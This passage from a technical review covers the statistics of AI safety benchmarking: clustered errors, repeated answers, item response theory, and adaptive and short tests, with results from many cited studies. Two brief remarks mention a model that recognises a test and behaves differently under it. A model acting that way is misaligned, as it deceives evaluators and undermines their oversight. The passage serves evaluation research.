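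Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the effect of the correction varied widely between tests. On the reading test RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. On DROP, another reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 MGSM questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones, and ρ was about 0.28.

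Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, so they also fail in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulation with clustered questions, letting a language model's accuracy vary between clusters. Both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. A Bayesian model did better. It gives each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall accuracy, and estimates from the data how widely the cluster accuracies spread. The comparison somewhat favours this Bayesian model, because they used the same model to generate the data.

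The clustered standard error formula would be unreliable on a small test because it has only a few clusters from which to estimate how much clusters differ. If no answer is harmful, it gives a standard error of zero, as the ordinary formula does.

Comparisons between models need different treatment from overall rates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers gave as much information about the overall rate as 407 independent answers would. The study leaves this correction out when comparing models, where it would wrongly widen the interval, because all four models answered every prompt and the differences between prompts largely cancel.

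The wider margin in *DiagnosticIQ*, 7.5 points, applies to one model's score. The margin on the difference between two models depends on how much the gap between them varies from rule to rule, and it could be much smaller. This weakens the paper's inference from the wider margin that three leading models within a point of each other can't be separated. Miller gives a clustered formula for the margin on a difference, which uses the item-by-item differences in place of the scores.

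### Planning by the number of sources

A tester with a fixed budget would want to know the loss before running the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict it. Qiu estimated ρ on one part of the data, used it to predict how much a score would vary if the same number of problems came from fewer sources, and checked the prediction against many simulated tests drawn from the rest of the data.

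One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, in which each template for a school mathematics problem has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu generated answers with a small mathematics model and drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems for each design:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% interval contains the true score | Interval from resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
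| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so a reader could not have told from the results that the last design was much less precise.

Pilot data from 15 of the 100 original questions gave a typical ρ of 0.74. From this, the textbook design effect predicts that the score will vary 2.77 times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio on the held-out questions was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template test used a large share of the pool, so its score varied less than the formula predicts. Sampling a fraction *f* of the available sources without replacement multiplies the between-source variance by 1 − *f*, and correcting for this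 raised the prediction to 3.49. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

The other dataset was SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories and published results for 129 AI systems. Repositories had a ρ of about 0.037, so they matter much less than templates. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random. When the test used at least two repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well.

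Qiu also used the pilot ρ to correct intervals after a test, multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect. On tests with few sources, the corrected intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Resampling the sources within the test did worse. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, its intervals never contained the true score, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

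The most useful finding for safety testers is that a developer who kept the item-by-item results for the last release can estimate ρ from them instead of running a new pilot. A new pilot makes less sense for a single test, since the mathematics pilot used 2,560 model calls and one full test used 1,600. However, Qiu studied no safety prompts, and ρ depends on both the model and the test, so a change in safety training could alter it. The repair also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the intervals for that score contained the true value only 76% of the time. A worst-case safety score over 16 attempts has the same form.

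Some groupings of items don't reduce precision. In a third dataset, MATH-500, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty as a source. Scores varied far more when each simulated test drew 12 of the 35 combinations at random, but when every test had the same mix, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. By the same logic, if a safety test always has 20 prompts in each of 16 policy areas, differences in difficulty between areas don't reduce its precision, but drawing an area's 20 prompts from two templates does.

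### Asking the same prompt again

Repeated answers are tempting because nobody has to write anything. Suppose a tester collects *k* answers to each of *n* prompts. The variance of a single score splits into two parts. The between-prompt part, σ²_between, is the variance of the query risk *r*(*x*) from one prompt to another. The within-prompt part, σ²_within, is the average of *r*(*x*)(1 − *r*(*x*)), and it comes from the model's own randomness. The variance of the test's average is then

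σ²_between / *n* + σ²_within / (*nk*)

This is the same design effect, with the *k* answers to each prompt as the cluster. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, so shrinking the first requires more prompts.

How much this matters depends on how the harm is distributed across prompts. The three models below all have a harm rate of 5%, and each answers 100 prompts.

| Model's behaviour | Standard error, 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers per prompt | Unlimited answers |
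|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 5% risk | 2.2 points | 0.7 | 0 |
| One prompt in 10 has a 50% risk, the rest none | 2.2 points | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| One prompt in 20 always draws harm, the rest never | 2.2 points | 2.2 | 2.2 |

For all three, 1,000 different prompts, each answered once, would give a standard error of 0.7 points. For the same number of runs, new prompts are never worse than repeats, so repeats make sense only because new prompts cost more to write.

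In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Safety tests may gain less. If a model always refuses nine prompts in ten, and its chance of complying with the rest is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, repeated answers can cut the variance by at most about 35%.

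Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much its word choice varies, to zero. In the evenly spread example, the model would then always succeed or always fail on each question, which would triple the between-question variance. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 30% of the time at normal settings may look safe at zero.

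*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often answers change by putting 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one of the verdicts "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. The judge caused some of the changes. It gave mixed verdicts on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen2.5-7B produced exactly the same text five times.

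Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is unreliable and recommends at least three. That is good advice for finding out which prompts are dangerous, but not necessarily for estimating a harm rate. Lucky refusals on some prompts tend to offset unlucky failures on others, so the average of single answers is correct in the long run. Using the majority verdict from several answers to each prompt is worse for estimating a harm rate, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 40% of the time would count as safe.

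One answer per prompt works badly when the tester needs details about each prompt. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate each model's safety from the difficulty of each request in each language, using MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. To choose the number of answers per prompt, they simulated models whose answers depended on one underlying level of safety, and measured how much of the variation in the results the main pattern explained. It explained 24% with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. They chose ten, which required 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations. The real models' answers were also less consistent in languages with little training data, such as Javanese and Swahili, so repeats are more useful in those languages.

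Repeated answers are also more useful for comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the remaining variance between questions is usually smaller than the variance between repeated answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, giving both models the same questions makes it possible to detect a difference of about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers this to about 2 to 4. These gains come from mathematics and programming, where models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging helps little when two models refuse nearly everything every time, because their answers hardly vary.

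Wang adds that the between-question term disappears if the tester cares only about the specific questions in the test. Someone who runs all 400 HarmBench prompts and wants only the HarmBench score can remove all the remaining sampling error by repeating each prompt. Running a random 200 of the 400 would leave half the between-prompt variance that the formula gives for 200 prompts. Neither result has a margin of error that covers harmful requests outside HarmBench.

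Some errors, such as the leniency of a judge that marks the whole test, affect every answer, and neither repeats nor new prompts reduce them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges mark 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between items made up 20.8%. Asking the same judge again about the same answer addressed less than 0.5% of the variance.

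Kaur raises the more troubling possibility that a model which recognises a test might adopt one policy for all of it. Its answers would then all depend on a single decision, which would limit how much the tester could learn, however many prompts the test contained.

### Are ten languages ten items or one?

MultiJail's 3,150 prompts come from 315 requests, and the number of independent items among them depends on the population behind the harm rate.

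If the tester wants the average harm rate for harmful requests in general, with these ten languages weighted equally, the languages are fixed, like policy areas, and only the requests are a sample. Each request is then a cluster of ten translations. If refusals were as closely correlated across languages as the mathematics answers in MGSM, each cluster would be worth about 2.8 independent items, and the whole set about 890. The correlation for refusals could easily be different.

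If the population is English-speaking users, each request is one item and the test has 315 items. Across 16 configurations of the Grok models, Zhang and colleagues counted 22.0% of answers as unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali, so pooling the translations with the English requests would understate the English rate.

A comparison of English with Bengali has 315 pairs, and the close relation between translations is an advantage, as in any paired comparison.

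A claim about all the world's languages is much harder to support, because the ten languages tested are then a sample too, and a small one. If harm rates differ between languages with a standard deviation of 3 points, that alone contributes about 0.95 points to the standard error, whether the test has 315 requests or 30,000. Even this figure assumes that the languages were chosen at random, which is rare in multilingual tests.

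The tested models can form clusters as well. Zhang and colleagues report that 22 of their 61 configurations were least safe in English, contrary to the usual expectation. The 61 configurations are 16 models at various sampling settings, and the 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, the count was 6 of 16, which is almost the same share but is based on far fewer independent cases.

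All of this assumes that a translation has the same meaning as the original request. Native speakers checked 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car became a request to warm one up. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Errors like these can make the answers to a request less alike across languages, which lowers ρ and raises the effective sample size, even though some of the translated requests are no longer harmful.

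## How item response theory finds the informative items

Related items waste runs because their answers overlap, but an unrelated item can also waste runs if every model responds to it the same way. If every model tested so far has refused a request, one more model will probably refuse it too, and the tester learns nothing about which model is safer. The same is true of a request that every model answers harmfully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped these unanimous items and any with no valid answers, which cut their 5,255 items to 5,067. Many of the remaining items were nearly unanimous.

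Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams such as the GRE, measures how informative each test item is. In safety testing, the language model is the test-taker and a safe answer counts as correct.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The most common version is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability that a model answers an item safely as

P = σ( *a*(θ − *b*) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

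The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. In a safety test, the three quantities mean the following:

- Ability, θ, is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- Difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering the item safely. An item with a high *b* draws harmful answers even from fairly safe models.
- Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance changes around *b*. If *a* is close to zero, safe and unsafe models pass the item at almost the same rate.

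A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it for all eight of their safety benchmarks, because discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one.

The ability scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale so that the calibration models, whose answers are used to estimate the item values, have an average ability of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

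### How much one answer reveals

Suppose a model answers *n* items that all have the same *a* and *b*. The standard error of its pass rate is √(P(1 − P)/*n*), as for any proportion. To turn an error in P into an error in θ, divide by the slope of the curve, which is how much P rises for each unit of ability. For this curve the slope is *a*P(1 − P), so

SE(θ) = √( P(1 − P)/*n* ) / ( *a*P(1 − P) ) = 1 / √( *n* × *a*²P(1 − P) )

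The quantity *a*²P(1 − P) is the item's Fisher information at ability θ. Information adds across items even when they differ, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the sum. The table shows the information from two items of difficulty 0.

| Model's ability θ | Chance of a safe answer, *a* = 2 | Information, *a* = 2 | Information, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
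| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An item is most informative when its difficulty equals the model's ability. Its information at that point is *a*²/4, where *a* is the item's discrimination. Doubling the discrimination quadruples this peak but also narrows it, so if two items have the same difficulty, the less discriminating one is more informative for a model whose ability is far enough from that difficulty.

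Ten items with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 have a total information of 10 for a model of ability 0, which gives a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. For a model of ability 3, the same ten items give a standard error of about 3.2. Reducing that to 0.32 would take about 1,000 such items.

This is a serious problem for very safe models. A model of ability 3 answers all ten items safely 98% of the time, and a model of ability 6 practically always does. To avoid an infinite estimate after a perfect score, testers usually add a prior that treats abilities as normally distributed around 0. With that prior, a perfect score gives both models an estimate of about 1.3, which is far too low.

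Telling very safe models apart takes items with difficulties between 3 and 6, which are requests that these models still answer harmfully about half the time. A bank written for weaker models may contain few or none of these, and IRT can only find hard items that someone has already written. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that items no calibration model passed all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so a better model soon reaches items whose fitted difficulties don't distinguish them.

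The formula for the standard error also assumes that, once θ is known, the answer to one item does not help predict the answer to another. Ten paraphrases of one request break this assumption, so the true standard error is larger than 0.32.

### Ability is not a harm rate

A model's expected harm rate depends on both its ability and the bank of items used to test it. The rate is the average of 1 − P over the bank's items. For example, a model of ability 1 has an expected harm rate of 1.8% on a bank whose items all have discrimination 2 and difficulty −1. With the same discrimination, the rate is 12% if the items have difficulty 0 and 88% if they have difficulty 2. None of these is the harm rate in real use, which depends on what users ask.

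The ability scale spreads out the safest models without adding evidence about them, so a large gap in ability near the top can correspond to a small gap in harm rate. On the Anthropic Red Team set in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, models that answered 95.7% and 99.9% of the items safely were nearly five units apart in ability. The set has 1,000 items, so the safer model's place on the scale depends on a single harmful answer.

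*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) prefers ability to a raw score partly because correct answers to harder items should count for more. The two-parameter model doesn't work that way when all models answer the same items. Leaving the prior aside, the estimated ability is the θ at which

Σ *a*P(θ) = Σ *a*·*x*

where *x* is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. Each safe answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, and it makes no difference whether the item was easy or hard. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones can therefore get the same ability as a model that does the opposite, although the first pattern is so improbable that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use it as a warning sign of a model that behaves differently under test. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, because it lets the tester put their results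 on one scale.

### Fitting the model

To estimate the item values, the tester needs the calibration models' answers to every item in the bank. Software then searches for the model abilities and the item difficulties and discriminations that best explain which answers were safe and which were harmful.

Each calibration model answers each item only once, so an item's parameter estimates are uncertain when there are few models. The highest estimates of discrimination (*a*) are the least trustworthy. If an item happens to split the calibration models perfectly, with every safer model passing and every less safe one failing, the best-fitting *a* is infinite. A tester who picks the items with the highest *a* will therefore pick many whose estimates are high only by chance.

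Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second, and the figure for HarmBench was 38%. Priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The team recommends such priors as standard practice because language model studies have tens or hundreds of test-takers, while human exams have thousands.

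### A fixed short test, step by step

A fixed short test gives every model the same selected items.

1. The tester collects the calibration models' answers to every item in the bank.
2. They describe each item by its IRT values, or simply by the list of calibration models that passed it.
3. They choose the items, either by clustering or by ranking. Clustering groups items with similar descriptions, keeps the item nearest the centre of each group, and weights it by the size of the group. Ranking keeps the items with the most Fisher information, summed over the calibration models.
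4. The new model answers the chosen items and the judge scores the answers.
5. The tester uses these scores to predict the score on the whole bank.

Clustering and ranking choose different kinds of items. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Anchor Points* that choosing items for their power to separate models tends to leave out the very easy and very hard ones, so the selection no longer resembles the bank. Ranking also doesn't filter out repetition. If an excellent item has ten paraphrases, all ten will rank near the top, whereas clustering would probably group them together and keep one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* uses a more careful form of ranking that adds items one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the calibration models' combined standard error. This prevents the test from concentrating on models of typical ability,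 but it doesn't detect paraphrases either.

The last step matters because the raw score on selected items can be far from the score on the bank. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimate the new model's ability from the items it answered, use the fitted curves to predict its answers to all the others, and combine the two:

estimated score = ( Σ *x* over the items run + Σ P(θ) over the items not run ) / *N*

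where *N* is the size of the bank. Suppose a tester runs 20 hard items from a bank of 1,000 and 3 answers are harmful, a raw rate of 15%. If the fitted curves predict 45 harmful answers to the other 980 items, the estimated harm rate for the bank is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the fitted curves, so it is only as good as they are.

Maia Polo and colleagues therefore average this prediction with the weighted score on the chosen items, which is noisier but does not depend on the curves. The weighted score's share of the average is *B*²/(*B*² + *v*), where *B* is the typical error of the predictions on calibration models left out of the fit, and *v* is the variance of the weighted score. This share grows as the tester collects more data, so the estimate relies less on the IRT model. If *B* is 2 percentage points and the individual scores have a variance of 0.2,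 the share is 17% with 100 random items and 67% with 1,000.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve that predicts the full score from the short-test score and the estimated ability.

### Adaptive testing, step by step

Adaptive testing chooses the items separately for each model, while the test is running.

1. The tester starts with an ability estimate of 0, the average for the calibration models.
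2. A program calculates the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate and picks the highest.
3. The model answers that item and the judge scores the answer.
4. The program updates the estimate using all the answers so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a set number of items or a small enough standard error.

Suppose a bank has items of discrimination 2 at every difficulty, and the first item has difficulty 0. If the model answers it safely, the estimate rises to 0.52 under the normal prior, so the next item has difficulty of about 0.5. A second safe answer raises the estimate to 0.90. If the model then answers an item of difficulty 0.9 harmfully, the estimate falls to 0.62. Each answer moves the estimate less as evidence accumulates.

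The program looks for items that the model has an even chance of passing, so if the bank has enough of them, safe and unsafe models alike will give harmful answers to about half their items. The raw harm rate from an adaptive test is therefore meaningless, and a model's safety has to be judged from θ.

A test that stops at a set standard error can vary in length. Hofmann and colleagues tested one model at successive points in its training and stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

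Adaptive and fixed tests both need the same table of calibration answers in advance. An adaptive test also needs the fitted curves and the whole bank ready to run. A judge must score each answer before the next item starts, which is impractical with human judges. Adaptive testing also loses paired comparisons, since two models may share few items. A fixed test has none of these requirements once someone has chosen its items, and any laboratory can run it in one batch.

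### From Anchor Points to Fluid Benchmarking

Researchers first developed these methods for tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the results of many earlier models were already public. They tested the methods on whether models answered correctly, and results on safety benchmarks came later.

Anchor Points (2023) is the simplest of them and does not use IRT. Vivek and colleagues noticed that many pairs of questions are redundant, because models that are confident in the right answer to one are also confident in the right answer to the other. They clustered questions by how strongly this confidence correlated across ten calibration models, then ranked 77 other models on six language tasks. Averaged over test sizes from 1 to 30 questions, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for random questions. The advantage levelled off as tests grew towards 100 questions,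 and on large tests random selection could do better. None of the anchor points they tried represented a small group of unusual questions well. This weakness is worrying for safety tests, because a model may fail on an unusual kind of request.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues replaced confidence, which many commercial models do not reveal, with IRT values estimated from right and wrong answers. They calibrated on three quarters of the 395 models for which they had public results. Using 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they estimated a model's full score to within 2 points on average, even for models newer than the calibration models.

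Careful selection and prediction reduced the number of questions needed by roughly a factor of four, much less than the cut from 14,000 questions to 100 suggests. For a model that gets 65% right, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.8 points on average, and about 400 random questions would match the method's 2-point error. The rest of the reduction was possible because 14,000 questions were far more than a 2-point error required.

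*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from over 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number, or about 143 items per benchmark. The selected items could still reconstruct each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 points. A random sample of the same size would have a typical error of nearly 4 points, and it would need about ten times as many items to match the selected ones. Few testers will ever have results from 5,000 models on a safety bank. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) uses the same kind of data, a table of models' results on each item, but treats the choice of items as a mathematical optimisation problem.

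Hofmann and colleagues developed an adaptive method called Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted curves to the results of 102 models, then tested six others at 61 to 94 points each during training. To check whether a score reflected a real skill, they used it to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten items, the predicted rank was wrong by an average of 10.1 places using adaptive estimates, 14.1 using ability estimates from random items, and 20.0 using raw scores on random items. With 500 items, the three methods were almost equal, at 8.3, 8.4 and 9.1 places.

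Most of the improvement in predicted ranks came from using abilities instead of raw scores. Choosing items adaptively mainly made the results steadier from one training checkpoint to the next. With 100 items each, scores from tinyBenchmarks, which uses fixed tests built with IRT, fluctuated more than raw scores on random items and about five times as much as the adaptive scores.

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 of them on average, compared with 0.75 in a random test. If the official answer is wrong, good models are marked wrong as often as bad ones, so the question gets a low discrimination and the program skips it. Skipping low-discrimination items is a risk in safety testing, because the program would also skip a sound item about a harm that has little to do with general refusal behaviour.

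### Getting by with fewer calibration models

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) count the model calls these methods require. Testing *m* models on *k* items each, after ℓ preparatory calls for each of the bank's *N* items, takes *km* + ℓ*N* calls. Running 300 calibration models on the 28,659 items of the Open LLM Leaderboard would take 8.6 million calls for the preparation alone. Compared with running the whole bank every time, a short test would save calls only after the tester had evaluated about 300 more models. The tester can skip the preparatory calls if someone else has already published the calibration models' answers, but such answers rarely exist for a new safety test.

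Scales++ uses no calibration models. Instead, GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or social science knowledge it demands. Scales++ then clusters items with similar ratings and keeps one from each cluster. To predict the full score, it combines the tested model's weighted score on those items with an estimate of how that model's success falls as each kind of demand rises. The ratings take 16 calls per item, so the method saves calls overall only after about 16 models.

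Bean and colleagues compared the methods on the 95 most recent models in the leaderboard data. The figures are average errors in points. gp-IRT is the combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks*.

| Share of the bank | Items | Random | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | about 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | about 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | about 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | about 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

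Scales++ clearly beats random selection only in the smallest test, and even there the random result has a standard error of 0.5 points. The method also worked on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set with no public answer-level results. In a comparison using only six models, a 1% sample had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random one. It is unclear whether the method would work for safety testing, because how much reasoning a harmful request requires has no obvious connection with whether a model refuses it. A safety version would need different scales, perhaps for how openly the request states its purpose.

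In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) select items at random rather than by how informative they are, and use seven calibration models to decide how many to run. For each candidate size, they draw 10,000 random subsets, find each subset's largest gap between subset score and full score across the seven models, and record the 95th percentile of these gaps. They increase the size in equal steps and stop at the first size whose percentile is less than one point below the previous one. This gave 1,500 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, 400 of 1,319 in GSM8K (school mathematics) and 250 of 541 in IFEval (following instructions). On the seven models, no subset score was more than 2.62 points from the full score.

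Das and colleagues report that their MMLU subset had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 5.26 for tinyBenchmarks on the same models. But their subset has 15 times as many questions, and it was a luckier draw than most, since the average error over 100 random draws was 0.85. Still, the IRT prediction from tinyBenchmarks did worse than 100 randomly chosen questions would, which would be off by about 3.6 points on average for these seven models. For one model, the prediction was off by 17 points.

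MINCE probably does not need even seven calibration models, because the ordinary formula for a 95% margin uses none and gives nearly the same results as the simulations. For a random subset of *n* items from a bank of *N*, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*), where the last factor allows for the share of the bank tested. With *p* at one half, the worst case, the formula gives 2.4 points for the MMLU subset, 4.1 for GSM8K and 4.5 for IFEval, compared with 2.3, 4.1 and 4.5 in the simulations.

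The stopping rule also depends on the step size, which was 500 items for MMLU and 100 for GSM8K. With steps of 100, the rule would have stopped at about 400 MMLU questions, with a margin of 4.8 points. Das and colleagues advise checking the one-point threshold before using it in safety-critical work. The threshold would be too loose for rare harms. With a harm rate of 1% and steps of 100, the rule would stop at 200 items, with a margin of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the harm rate.

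## Short safety tests: what they recover and where they fail

Two studies from 2026 applied item response theory to safety benchmarks and checked their short tests on models that were not used to choose the items. Both found that a few dozen items, sometimes fewer than ten, can rank models in nearly the same order as the full item bank. But a random sample of items often did almost as well, and neither study tested the methods on a new model much safer, or much more harmful, than every model used for calibration.

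### Ranking ten models with six items

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers six banks. For each bank, the researchers set aside ten models at random, fitted the IRT curves to the rest, and gave the ten models short tests of increasing length. They compared the ten models' ranking on each short test with their ranking on the full bank, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random selections of ten models.

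Their measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the number of places by which a model's two ranks differ. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers aimed for 0.9, which leaves room for serious mistakes. If the safest of ten models drops to fourth place and the next three each move up one, the correlation is still 0.93.

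The table shows the results at the shortest test length at which adaptive testing reached 0.9. Adaptive testing never reached 0.9 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the longest length the researchers tried. The fixed test uses the one-at-a-time ranking from the previous section. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and a wrong answer counts as safe.

| Bank | Items in the bank | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
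|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptive items were enough, 99.9% fewer than the full bank. With 38 items, random selection reached 0.93 and adaptive selection 0.94, so adaptive testing saved at most 32 answers per model compared with random sampling. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 32 chat answers cost about 54 cents.

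On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection with nine items and slightly better with 17. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection led by 0.71 to 0.46 with 19 items, but random selection had caught up by 68. Random selection reached 0.9 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

A shortage of calibration models probably contributed. The researchers had SafetyBench results for only 29 models and set ten aside, so they estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from 19 answers. But WMDP also had only 19 calibration models, and adaptive selection still worked there. Another cause may be that the program kept choosing items of similar difficulty. A fixed test that drew evenly from four bands of difficulty reached 0.84 on SafetyBench with 68 items, while random and adaptive selection both reached 0.70.

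Variation in discrimination between a bank's items did not reliably predict how much careful selection would help. The researchers expected the largest gains where discrimination varies most, since a few excellent items can then replace many poor ones. AIR-Bench fit this pattern, but SimpleSafetyTests showed a large gain despite having the most uniform items of the six banks. SafetyBench, whose items were among the least uniform, did not fit the pattern either. For now, a tester has to find out whether selection helps by trying the short test on models whose full scores are already known.

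A high rank correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If a short test has a typical error of *e* and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between measured and true scores is about *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²). With an error of 7 points, the correlation is 0.91 if the models' harm rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.27 if the standard deviation is 2 points. Successive releases from one developer are likely to have a spread closer to the second, so a test that reproduces a leaderboard may be useless for comparing a new model with its predecessor.

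### Three abilities and three short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark. If safety were a single trait, the eight abilities would rise and fall together, but one underlying ability explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three explained 77%:

- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench, two other sets of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and rewards models for answering them. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on it.
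- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and a set of health questions called Health-ORSC.

The evidence is weakest for the third ability. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two abilities over three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judges match strings of text, so what they have in common may partly be the type of judge.

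This structure affects any attempt to shorten a combined safety score. When the team averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmarks partly cancelled each other out, and 25 adaptive items recovered the models' order with a correlation of only 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the correlation to 0.96. But models then score higher for refusing harmless requests, so the combined score is easier to recover from a few items but measures strictness rather than safety.

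The team then built a fixed 25-item test for each ability and tried it on held-out models, using 20 random splits with three quarters of the models for calibration. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that a random test's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its length.

| Ability | Error, 25 chosen items | Error, 25 random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random | Random items needed to match |
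|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 44 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 34 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 27 |

Careful selection was worth 19 extra items for refusal strictness but only two for contextual harm. The team put the random tests' scores through the same prediction step, which it had fitted to the calibration models, so a tester without calibration models would get larger errors than those in the random column.

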